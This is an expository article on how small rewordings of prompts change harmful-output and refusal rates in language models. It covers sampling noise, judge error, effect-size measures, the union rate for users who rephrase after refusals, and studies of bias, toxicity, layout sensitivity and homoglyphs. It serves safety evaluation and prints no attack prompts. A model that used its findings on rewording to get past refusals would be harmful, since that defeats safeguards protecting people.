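# How small changes in a prompt can cause large changes in harmful output: experiments, their design and what they imply for safety claims

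## What does an experiment on small prompt changes and harmful output measure?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's request, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and descriptions of any tools the model can use. Companies that offer such models to the public usually train them to refuse requests for harmful material, but a model can refuse a request and still comply when someone asks for the same thing in slightly different words. It can also refuse a harmless question because of how the user phrased it.

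Researchers make a deliberate, recorded change to a request (a perturbation), collect outputs for both versions, and compare how often the outputs are harmful. The results are easy to misread. Factors other than the wording can cause a difference between the two rates, and "slightly different" has at least four meanings, so two prompts can be slightly different in one sense and very different in another.

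### From a prompt to a harm rate

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. For a given prompt it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for what comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

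P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A prompt determines a probability distribution over every possible answer, and the reply the user sees is one sample from it.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters each draw. The software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that only two opening tokens matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and that the refusal token's score is 4 higher. At temperature 1 the odds in favour of refusal are e⁴, about 55 to 1, so the compliant opening comes up in about 1.8% of draws. At temperature 0.5 the odds are e⁸, nearly 3,000 to 1, and the figure falls to about 0.03%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the compliant opening never appears, although the scores are the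 same. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the general point that temperature 0 yields a single answer even where the model's distribution is wide, and so hides variation that sampling would show.

Developers build these models in two stages. A pre-trained model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam sheet. A safety-trained model is a pre-trained model with further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) showed that harmful output already depends on the prompt in pre-trained models. Safety training changes what an experiment can measure, because it shifts probability from compliance to refusal.

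Safety training rarely reduces the probability of a harmful answer to zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without trying to trick them. With one greedy answer per question, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. With 10,000 samples per question at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. None of the five is a frontier model, so these percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. But the same kind of gap can appear in any model that samples its answers, because a model can refuse on the first try even when its probability of answering harmfully is well above zero.

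Angell and colleagues define the probability of harm for a single prompt as the chance that an answer drawn from the model's distribution counts as harmful under a stated scoring rule. The harm rate estimates this probability. To calculate it, researchers draw a number of outputs, have a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) label each one, and take the harmful share. Harm rates measured under different scoring rules are not comparable, even for the same prompts. In this experiment the judge gave each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and only scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. A lower cut-off could not have lowered the rates. When Ganguli and colleagues measured toxicity, they counted rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language, which differs from practical help with a crime.

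Harm rates are also not comparable when they allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the attack success rate, which is the usual name for the harm rate when the prompts are attacks. They found a published comparison in which one attack method got a single output per prompt, while the other got credit if any of 392 sampled outputs succeeded. If a prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful output on each draw, the chance of at least one in 392 draws is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. With that 1% chance, a study that sampled one wording once and a similar wording several hundred times would find a large difference between them even if the change in wording had no effect.

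### Sampling, wording and judging

Even with the rule and the number of draws settled, a harm rate can vary for three reasons.

The first source of variation is sampling, because the same prompt can produce different outputs each time it is run. The variation that remains when nothing has been changed is the noise floor, and a wording effect has to be larger than that to be detected. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in which two conditions were identical byte for byte. Compared with the same baseline, the attack success rate was 0.99 percentage points lower in one and 3.12 points lower in the other, a gap of about 2 points with no difference in the prompts.

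The floor can also be close to zero. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to two models five times each. Even at temperature 0, 98% of the repeats from one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, differed in their text, yet no request that had received a safe answer received an unsafe one when repeated. The harm rate is calculated from the safety labels, which did not change with the text.

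The experiment aims to measure the effect of wording, which must be separated from random variation in sampling. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this for cultural survey questions, and its method also applies to harmful output. For each model and question, it computes one standard deviation over ten random seeds with the wording fixed, and another over 30 wordings with the temperature at 0. The second measure can miss changes in how often a model gives rare harmful answers, because at temperature 0 each wording produces only its greedy answer. A change in wording could raise the rate of a harmful answer from one draw in 10,000 to one in 100 without affecting this standard deviation.

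Then there is the judge, who makes mistakes. Call the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge catches the true positive rate, and the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags the false positive rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that on average

measured rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

If the judge has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate on the outputs of both wordings, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (true positive rate − false positive rate). With rates of 90% and 5%, a real difference of 20 points is measured as 17, which is tolerable. The larger problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between the two sets of outputs. In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured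 rates are 46% and 60% because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs. The paper extends this warning to comparisons between attack methods, and it applies equally to comparisons between wordings. For example, a prompt in another language may well produce answers in that language, and a judge who reads it badly would introduce a difference that isn't real.

When the judge is itself a language model, the wording of its own prompt can also affect the result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions to one judge model moved the measured harmful rate by up to 24.2 points. *JudgeSense* (2026) separates a judge's sensitivity to wording from its noise by comparing its agreement across two wordings of its instructions with its agreement across repeated runs of the identical prompt, which serves as the noise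 floor.

Messing's statistical model of evaluation error also has a term for the test items, because some requests draw harmful answers far more often than others. An experiment that compares wordings of the same request holds that term constant, which is the main reason for this design.

### What "unpredictable" means

Here, calling the effect of a small prompt change unpredictable means only that a model's result on one wording does not tell us its result on a similar one. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) bases a measure for harmless requests on this idea, looking for cases in which a model accepts one phrasing and refuses a nearly equivalent one. For harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues compared an original English wording with four rewordings on five models. Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests had a safe result in the original wording and an unsafe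 one in at least one rewording.

Sensitivity to small prompt changes differs from randomness under an unchanged prompt. Suppose a model produces harmful output 1% of the time at a given wording and at every similar wording. Nobody can predict with certainty whether the next response will be harmful, but the rate is predictable across those wordings. Conversely, a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would have no randomness, but it could still refuse a request at one wording and comply after a small change.

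*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the distinction exact by defining unpredictability as the smallest average error that any predictor from a permitted family can achieve. For the coin, even the best possible predictor has an error of 0.21 on a standard measure, the Brier score. For a deterministic system, a perfect predictor exists in principle, though finding it may be hopeless in practice. Unpredictability on this definition therefore depends on who is predicting and what tools they have. A safety test that uses one wording per request relies on a very crude predictor, one that always predicts the same behaviour for neighbouring wordings. The results of Zhou and colleagues show that this predictor fails for a noticeable minority of requests, but they don't show whether a better one could do well.

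The word is also used for abilities that appear as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues cite three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of early OpenAI models. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. An experiment on wording instead keeps the model the same and changes the prompt.

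### When is a change small?

The most mechanical way to measure the size of a prompt change is to count the character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one prompt into the other. Counting tokens comes closer to what the model processes, but the count depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the same edit can be a different size for two models. The original tool names in one of the benchmarks that Karamchandani and colleagues used average 3.47 tokens each under an OpenAI tokenizer and 5.86 under Claude Haiku 4.5's.

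Under a third definition, a change is small if the prompt still asks for the same thing, however many words are replaced. Most paraphrase studies have this definition in mind, but it takes work to show that a prompt meets it, because counting characters or tokens is not enough. Similarity of meaning also comes in degrees. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) had a model rewrite texts at three levels. The first keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) applied a strict standard to 285 prompts about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. A model rewrote each prompt with instructions to preserve details including the setting, the numbers, and the options and their order. Each rewrite then had to pass four separate checks, including one for equivalent meaning and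 one for a real change in wording, and 262 passed. The authors also read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes in meaning. Across the four models tested, the rewrites produced no statistically reliable shift in whether the living being or the object came first. The study measured priorities rather than harmful output, but it shows that rewording a prompt does not always have a detectable effect.

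The fourth definition ignores meaning and requires the threat and the scoring rule to stay the same. Karamchandani and colleagues need it because they test agents, models that act by calling tools, and the name of a tool is part of the prompt. They count a change as "threat-preserving" if the environment, the attacker's objective, the policy, the success criterion and the scoring mechanism all stay fixed, and only the text the agent sees changes. Renaming a tool from DNSPoisoning to DNSConfiguration qualifies because, although the names differ in meaning, the tool does the same damage and the benchmark scores it in the same way.

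These definitions classify some ordinary edits differently. Changing "Try to insult the reader" to "Try not to insult the reader" adds one word, or four characters including the space. By either count it is about as small as an edit can be, but it reverses the request. A study that ranked edits by length would list it as a tiny change with a huge effect, even though a working model should change its output here. The fourth definition also rejects it as a small change, since an insulting reply follows the first instruction and violates the second.

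Translating an English request into Chinese, by contrast, replaces every word, but a good translation still asks for the same thing. It is a small change only if size is measured by meaning rather than by characters. Zhou and colleagues included translation among their rewordings. On GPT-4o-mini, the harm rate rose from 7.6% to 13.5%, the only statistically reliable increase among the 20 combinations of model and rewording. The other reliable effects were decreases.

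It can be hard to tell whether changing a company name changes the meaning of a prompt. Safety tests often place a model in a staged scenario, say as an assistant with access to an invented firm's email. Replacing one invented name with another changes few characters and leaves the threat and the scoring rule the same. If both names are arbitrary labels, the meaning stays the same too. But if the new name resembles that of a real weapons maker or AI developer, it may add information about who is speaking and what is at stake, and a model that responded to that information would not be behaving erratically. The edit alone doesn't show which of these has happened. Karamchandani and colleagues had the same problem with tool names, so they sorted their changes by type before looking at the results.

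The right definition of a small change depends on the claim. For claims about typing errors, counting the changed characters is enough. To claim that users who ask for the same thing get different treatment, researchers have to check that the prompts have the same meaning. To claim that a benchmark score reflects the benchmark's phrasing, they only need to keep the threat and scoring rule fixed.

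### When is a change large?

The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured, and common measures can rank the same two results in opposite orders. Suppose that one edit raises a harm rate from 0.01% to 1%, and another raises a different harm rate from 40% to 60%. The second edit has the larger effect in percentage points (20 against 0.99), but the first has the larger effect as a ratio (100 against 1.5). The first also has the larger effect in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The first edit raises the log-odds by 4.6, from −9.21 to −4.60, and the second raises them by 0.8, from −0.41 to 0.41.

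| | 0.01% to 1% | 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.99 points | 20 points |
| Ratio | 100-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Change in log-odds | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Harmful outputs per million answers | 100 to 10,000 | 400,000 to 600,000 |
| Average number of draws until the first harmful output | 10,000 to 100 | 2.5 to 1.7 |

The second edit has about twenty times the effect of the first in percentage points, but the first has a far larger effect by ratio and by log-odds. Both comparisons are correct, and the choice depends on the purpose. Percentage points show how many more harmful outputs there would be if everybody used the new wording: an extra 200,000 per million outputs for the second edit and 9,900 for the first. Ratios are more useful for rare and severe outcomes, when a test of one wording may have given a figure that is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Angell and colleagues, who work with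 probabilities that small, describe the effects of rewriting in orders of magnitude.

Log-odds are less intuitive, but they are the right choice for comparing effects across requests with very different starting rates. The size of the change is the same whether it is calculated from the harmful rate or the safe rate. The first edit lowers the safe rate from 99.99% to 99%, a ratio of 0.99, which looks negligible, but the log-odds change is still 4.6, with the sign reversed. Log-odds also match the way the model computes. In the earlier example of two opening tokens at temperature 1, the gap of 4 between the scores is the log-odds of refusal. An edit that moves the gap by 1 therefore moves the log-odds by 1 from any starting point, although the change in percentage points could be tiny or substantial. The drawback, which ratios share, is that the change can't be calculated from a starting rate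 of zero, and zero harmful outputs in a few dozen draws is a very common result with a safety-trained model.

These measures all compare two wordings, and a larger set allows two more. One is the spread, the highest harm rate minus the lowest, which shows how much the published number could have differed if the tester had picked another phrasing. The spread needs careful interpretation because it never shrinks as wordings are added, and noise alone will produce one. For example, the two byte-identical conditions on GPT-5-mini have a spread of about 2 points.

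The union rate is the share of requests that produce a harmful output under at least one of the wordings tried. It can be high even when the spread is modest, because different requests fail under different wordings. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a union rate of 27.8%, though its harm rate is only 14.9% on the original wording and 6.5% to 14.3% on the four rewordings, a spread of 8.4 points across all five. Because the original wording has the highest rate, these separate rates alone would suggest that rewording is harmless or even protective. Excluding the rewordings that the judge thought had lost the original intent lowers the union rate only to 25.9%.

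The union rate is the relevant number for anyone worried about a persistent user who rephrases after each refusal. It has the same weakness as counting any success among 392 draws. It can only rise as wordings are added, so a union rate over five wordings isn't comparable to one over fifty. At any temperature above 0, part of the rise would come from the extra draws and would occur even if the user kept repeating the first wording.

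## What did the early experiments find?

The early experiments, published between 2020 and 2024, tested pre-trained models and the first safety-trained ones. Researchers designed most of them to study other topics, such as social bias, toxic language or the reliability of benchmarks, and measured the effect of a prompt change along the way. Companies have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The designs matter more because later researchers reused the prompts and scoring methods.

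### One word in a defendant's description

Ganguli and colleagues tested whether language models could predict whether a defendant will offend again (recidivism). They chose the task to show that a general-purpose model can have a harmful ability its developers never looked for, and they did not think anyone should use a language model to predict recidivism.

The data came from ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, which had collected records on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Each record includes a risk score from a tool called COMPAS and whether the person reoffended. COMPAS computes the score from 137 facts about the defendant. These do not include race, but ProPublica found the scores racially biased.

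The language models had up to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt began with 50 labelled cases, picked at random from the data, followed by a short description of a new defendant that gave their sex, age, charge, earlier convictions and juvenile charges. It ended with the question of whether this person would commit another crime within two years. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next token with what the person had actually done. They did not need to sample answers or use a judge, which removed two of the usual sources of error. A second version of the prompt also included the defendant's race.

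| | Accuracy | Ratio of false positive rates, Black to white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| Largest model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |

A false positive here is a person who the model predicted would reoffend but who did not. A ratio of 1 would mean that this mistake was equally common for both groups. Adding race did not significantly change accuracy, but the ratio rose by almost half.

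An invented example shows how both can be true. Take 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who did not reoffend. Without race in the prompt, a model wrongly flags 240 of the Black defendants and 160 of the white ones, a ratio of 1.5. With race, it wrongly flags 275 and 125, a ratio of 2.2. The total is 400 both times, so accuracy is unchanged if the model's other mistakes stay the same. But the model now wrongly flags 35 more Black defendants and 35 fewer white ones, which a test of overall accuracy would miss. A harm rate is also an average, so two wordings of a prompt can have equal harm rates while the harm falls on different people.

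It is less certain that one added word caused the shift. The paper explains how the defendant's description changed, but not whether the 50 labelled cases changed as well. If they did, the edit added race to the prompt 51 times, 50 of them alongside a known outcome, and the model could have inferred a link between race and reoffending from those examples. If the labelled cases left race out, the shift would have to come mainly from associations learned in pre-training. Ganguli and colleagues think that both sources probably contributed. To separate them, a researcher would need four conditions, with race present or absent in the examples and, independently, in the final description.

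The text also gives no margin of error for the ratios. If the test included 1,000 people of each race who did not reoffend, chance in the selection of those people would give the ratio of 2.21 a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.7. The ratio of 1.5 is well below that interval, so the difference between the two prompts is probably not due to that chance alone. COMPAS's ratio of 1.92 is inside the interval, so the claim that the model is less fair than COMPAS is much less certain. The interval is also too narrow, because it ignores chance in the selection of the 50 cases the model saw.

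The ratio of 2.21 doesn't match the false positive rates given for it in a footnote, which are 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. Those rates give a ratio of 2.38, and ordinary rounding could bring it down only to 2.33. The white rate may be a misprint for 13.6%, which would give 2.21, or somebody may have rounded a Black rate of nearly 28% to 30%. Either way, the ratio stays well above 1.5 and the direction of the result doesn't change.

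COMPAS's rates, given in the same footnote, are 45% and 24%. The language model wrongly flagged a smaller share of people of each race than COMPAS did. The gap between the races was 17 percentage points for the model and 21 for COMPAS, so the model is fairer by that measure, although it is less fair by the ratio of the two rates. The ratio of the two groups' accuracy showed no clear trend with model size, whether or not the prompt included race.

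Ganguli and colleagues took the prompt from an earlier experiment with human participants, most of whom had little or no experience of criminal justice. Leaving out race made no significant difference to their accuracy or fairness. This suggests that mentioning race affected the models more than it affected people, though only a reported test on the models' ratios could establish that. Mentioning race also adds a fact about the defendant instead of just rewording the prompt, so the experiment measures what a model does with sensitive information, not whether it is erratic.

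### Swapping one religious group for another

A year earlier, changing one word had a much larger effect in a simpler experiment. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave the pre-trained GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a", which sound like the start of a joke, and had it continue the text 100 times at temperature 1. They counted 66 of the 100 continuations as violent, compared with about 15% when they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians". With 100 samples, the margin of error on a rate of 66% is about 9 points in either direction, so chance cannot explain a gap of about 50 points.

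The scoring is the weaker part. A continuation counted as violent if it contained any of about two dozen words or word fragments, including "kill", "ax" and "shot". Taken literally, that rule also counts "skill", "taxi" and "shot" in the sense of a drink. In one continuation printed in the paper, two men order shots of vodka in a bar. Such errors probably raised the measured rate of violence for every group. They would distort the comparison only if they were more common for some groups than for others, which is quite possible when the continuations are about different things.

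Abid and colleagues also tried to lower the rate of violent continuations by putting a short compliment before the prompt, such as "Muslims are hard-working." Across 50 positive adjectives and 500 prompts, the rate fell from 66% to 46%. With the six best adjectives, it fell to 20% in a further 120 prompts. Retesting those six was sensible because each adjective had only about ten outputs in the first round, so some would have ranked highest by luck. It was hard to guess which adjectives would work. "Calm", close to the opposite of violent, had no significant effect, while "luxurious" worked well, apparently because it turned the story towards money.

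Replications on later models had more complicated results. OpenAI had since retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to make it less toxic, and called the result InstructGPT. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) ran a preregistered replication on this model. Across 600 continuations, they found violence in about 3% of those about Muslims and in none of those about Christians or Hindus.

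Part of the fall from 66% comes from stricter scoring. Hemmatian and Varshney had people read the continuations that matched the keywords, and counted only those in which the character from the prompt committed a violent crime. In 27% of the violent continuations someone else committed the violence, and in 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. Removing the same shares from the original 66% would lower it only to about 38%, so stricter scoring cannot explain most of the drop, and retraining probably does.

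They then replaced the group label with an invented name that is common among Muslims, Christians or Hindus. Violent continuations rose from 5 in 600 to 30 in 480, roughly a sevenfold increase in the rate, and 18 of the 30 followed Muslim names. The names of real celebrities produced fewer, 14, perhaps because the model had other things to write about them. Safety training had almost removed the violent response to the word "Muslim", but it had done much less to weaken the associations behind the word, and a test using only the original wording would have missed them.

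The improvement did not last into the next model either. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) ran larger samples on InstructGPT and added its successor, ChatGPT. With names in the prompt, the two models had similar rates of violent output. The plain group label had looked almost safe on InstructGPT, but ChatGPT's bias with that label was many times stronger, though still weaker than the bias Abid and colleagues had reported for GPT-3. The developer had not set out to make this change. A result about wording may therefore not carry over from one version of a model to another, even a newer one.

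### Toxic output from ordinary sentences

While Abid and colleagues tested one sentence thoroughly, the best-known early study of toxic language used a huge number of prompts and only a few outputs from each. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 English sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. Five pre-trained models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, each generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, estimated the probability that each text was toxic, and any text scoring 0.5 or above counted as toxic.

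Harmless openings often led to toxic text, and this was the result that drew attention. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of the non-toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, compared with 82% to 90% of the toxic prompts. The rate for a single output can be much lower. GPT-3's figure for non-toxic prompts was 50%, which would require only a 2.7% chance per output if every prompt carried the same risk. The prompts differ in risk, so the average chance per output must have been higher than 2.7%, but the published figure isn't enough to work out how much higher.

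The classifier also made mistakes. The researchers read 100 outputs from GPT-2 and agreed with its labels 80% of the time, compared with 88% for text written by people. They warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity when a text mentions a minority group. In an experiment that swaps the group named in a prompt, an output that repeats the name can therefore score higher even if it is otherwise no worse.

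Gehman and colleagues compared a set of toxic prompts with a set of non-toxic ones. The two sets contain different sentences from different web pages and differ in subject and style as well as toxicity, so the gap between their results does not isolate the effect of changing a prompt. The comparison is useful for estimating how often a model produces toxic text in ordinary use. Measuring the effect of a change requires altering part of a prompt and keeping the rest the same.

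The data does contain a few leads for such a test. On 1,225 of the prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation that the classifier scored as highly toxic. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but among those that looked innocent, the researchers noticed opening quotation marks and the beginnings of stock phrases, such as "full of". An opening quotation mark is a single character, yet it may make a model more likely to continue with speech, which could be rude. This is only an observation, though, and confirming it would require running the same prompts with and without the quotation mark.

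Later models continued to follow the tone of their prompts. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google model of that name, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely tracked that of the prompt. In the human-written sentences that Gehman and colleagues split into halves, by contrast, the toxicity of the two halves was almost uncorrelated. Part of that difference is an artefact of sampling sentences from bands of overall toxicity. If a sentence in the most toxic band has a harmless first half, its second half has to be toxic. Gehman and colleagues partly reduced toxic output by training GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to toxic output at least once in 25 tries fell from 48% to 23%.

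Ganguli and colleagues used the same collection for their toxicity test. They drew 1,000 prompts, half of them toxic and half not, and sampled 25 responses to each from models of several sizes. A different classifier scored every response between 0 and 1. They then fitted a linear regression, which in outline is

toxicity score = effect of model size + effect of a toxic prompt + error.

The score rose smoothly with model size, and Ganguli and colleagues cite work that found a very similar trend in DeepMind's Gopher models. They caution that it is unclear how a rise in the score would look to a human reader.

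This experiment cannot show the effect of a small prompt change, because it does not vary the wording of any prompt. Every model received the same 1,000 prompts, so differences between models cannot come from the prompts. The regression includes a term for toxic prompts, but that term compares one group of sentences with another, as in the original study. The term also has a single value for all model sizes, so if larger models had been more sensitive to the tone of a prompt, the regression would have averaged the difference away. The recidivism test and the toxicity test come from the same paper, but only the recidivism test provides evidence about small changes in wording.

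### Changes that a reader would hardly notice

Edits that carry no meaning produced more puzzling results than changes to race or religion, which do carry meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied layout: the punctuation after a label such as "Answer", the spacing between fields, capital letters, and whether a list of options runs A, B, C or I, II, III. They wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent layouts and applied it to 53 tasks, all classification or multiple choice. Within each task, they kept the worked examples in the prompt and their order the same.

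With ten random layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76. In the most extreme example printed in the paper, the two layouts differed only by a colon after each of two labels. Llama-2-7B, one of Meta's smaller models, had to sort short passages into four kinds of stereotype. It was right 4.3% of the time with the colons, far worse than random guessing, and 82.6% of the time without them.

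Spreads like this depend on how many layouts the researchers try. When they tested 320 layouts instead of ten, the median spread for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was 17.1 points. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had gone through safety training, varied less, with a median spread of 6.4 points, but its accuracy on one task still varied by 56 points. Headline figures such as the 76-point spread are extremes and don't show how much accuracy usually varies.

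Sclar and colleagues also checked whether the effect of a layout is predictable from its neighbours. They took chains of three layouts, each one edit away from the last, and measured how often accuracy rose at both steps or fell at both steps. If small edits had gradual effects, this should happen often. It happened in 32.4% of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others, close to the 33.3% expected if the accuracies were in random order. Sclar and colleagues therefore suspect that making one small improvement after another isn't a reliable way to find a good layout. A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two Llama 2 models beat the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it lost by at least 2 points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

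An edit can also change many answers while barely changing accuracy. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 on 1,000 questions from each of 11 classification tasks, using 24 variations of the prompt. Adding a single space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's 11,000 answers. Its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%, a net loss of perhaps 20 correct answers. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right almost cancelled out, as the errors did in the recidivism test.

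Some of those 500 changes may be noise rather than effects of the space, since a commercial model's output can vary even at the temperature of 0 that Salinas and Morstatter used. The software for Llama 2 strips spaces from the ends of a prompt, so the edit never reached those models.

Larger edits changed more answers. Asking for the answer in a particular data format changed at least 10% of answers, and GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 79.6% across formats. A majority vote across the formats was 79.9% accurate, slightly better than any single format. Salinas and Morstatter also found that the larger Llama 2 models changed their answers less often. Sclar and colleagues had seen large spreads in accuracy at every model size, but they used a different kind of prompt and reported the highest and lowest accuracy instead of the number of changed answers, so the two findings don't directly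 conflict.

None of this is evidence about harm, since a model that mislabels a film review because of a missing colon hasn't given anyone dangerous help. Choosing whether to refuse or comply does resemble a two-way classification task, so an edit that changes a model's label might also change whether it refuses. But safety training pushes models strongly towards refusing harmful requests, which makes a stray space less likely to matter, and the rewordings that Zhou and colleagues tried on such requests seldom raised the harm rate reliably. The formatting studies' most relevant result on refusal was an increase in it. Salinas and Morstatter added jailbreaks, texts that users share to get past a model's restrictions, to ordinary questions. With two of these texts, GPT-3.5 failed to give a usable answer about 90% of the time, mostly because it refused.

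Researchers now treat sensitivity to layout as a general measurement problem. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), lists it among the factors that determine how much a benchmark score can be trusted. Evaluation practice has been slower to change. The survey cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

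Image generators can react to a change that is invisible on the screen. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, studied letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, such as the Greek omicron, which resembles "o". When they replaced one letter of a minor word in a request for a picture of an actress, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced women with the stereotyped features, clothing and jewellery of the culture that uses the foreign letter. To measure the effect, they used another model, Stable Diffusion, to generate pairs of images from prompts with and without one foreign character. Both images in a pair started from the same random seed, so chance could not account for the difference between them. Most of the text experiments lacked this control. DALL-E 2 offered no way to fix the seed, and its results varied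 much more. The researchers traced the cause to the text encoder, the component that turns the prompt into numbers, which had learned to associate the characters of each alphabet with a culture. An encoder trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association, and retraining the original encoder to treat five of the look-alikes as Latin letters removed nearly all of the effect. The paper reports similar behaviour in later versions of Stable Diffusion, up to 2.1.

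## How can a test show that the wording caused the change?

Most early experiments compared the outputs of a changed prompt and an unchanged one and attributed the difference to the change. That conclusion holds only if nothing else differed between the two runs and if some other edit of the same size would have had less effect. Later experiments have tried to meet both conditions. Zhou and colleagues took most of the necessary precautions when they tested reworded harmful requests, but the few they missed affect what their results mean.

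### Holding everything else constant

Before collecting any outputs, a researcher should write down the hypothesis, including the wordings, the models, the measure and whether the harm rate is expected to rise or fall. Testing four rewordings on five models makes 20 comparisons with the original wording. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would look significant even if wording had no effect.

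The measure has to be part of that plan because two reasonable measures can support opposite conclusions. When Zhou and colleagues translated the requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 58.6% of them, down from 71.4% in English, which suggests weaker safety. But its harm rate also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Both rates could fall because the judge scored refusal and harmful content separately, and an answer that goes along with the request without giving usable help can count as neither. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing these numbers can report either conclusion. Researchers have the same kind of freedom in wording the judge's instructions, as *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* showed.

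The wordings also have to be fixed before the experiment starts, so that every model receives exactly the same text. If the tested model is instead told to translate or rephrase a request and then answer it, the test measures its ability to rewrite as well as its ability to refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models would each give a harmful answer to 30% of well-translated requests, but one translates 90% of requests properly and the other only 50%. If a badly translated request never leads to a harmful answer, the measured harm rates are 27% and 15%, and the worse translator looks safer. A model may also refuse the instruction to rephrase, in which case the output doesn't show whether it would have refused the reworded request.

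Using a different model for the rewriting removes most of this problem. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, paraphrase their 313 harmful questions, and the service refused four of them because of biological risk. Losing four questions hardly changes an average, but the loss isn't random, because it falls on one of the most serious kinds of harm. Even ordinary text can trigger a refusal. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini declined to paraphrase 31 of 53,966 benchmark questions.

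A translation program doesn't refuse to reword harmful requests, so Zhou and colleagues used one for three of their four rewordings. The first was a full translation into Chinese. The second replaced only the noun phrases with Chinese, and the third was an English paraphrase made by translating the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. The fourth, an indirect or hypothetical version of the request, needed a language model, and they used DeepSeek-V3. That was an awkward choice because DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the five models they tested, so although all five received the same text, DeepSeek-V3 was responding to its own output.

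The rest of the set-up must also stay fixed: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the model version, the temperature, the maximum answer length and the scoring rule. A company can replace the model behind a service without telling its users, so researchers need to check the version while the experiment runs. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately models call software tools, and their program stopped an experiment if the provider's reply named a different model. They also fixed their list of 150 test items before the first run and stored a hash of it, a short code computed from the list that would reveal any later change. Researchers cannot control some settings. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

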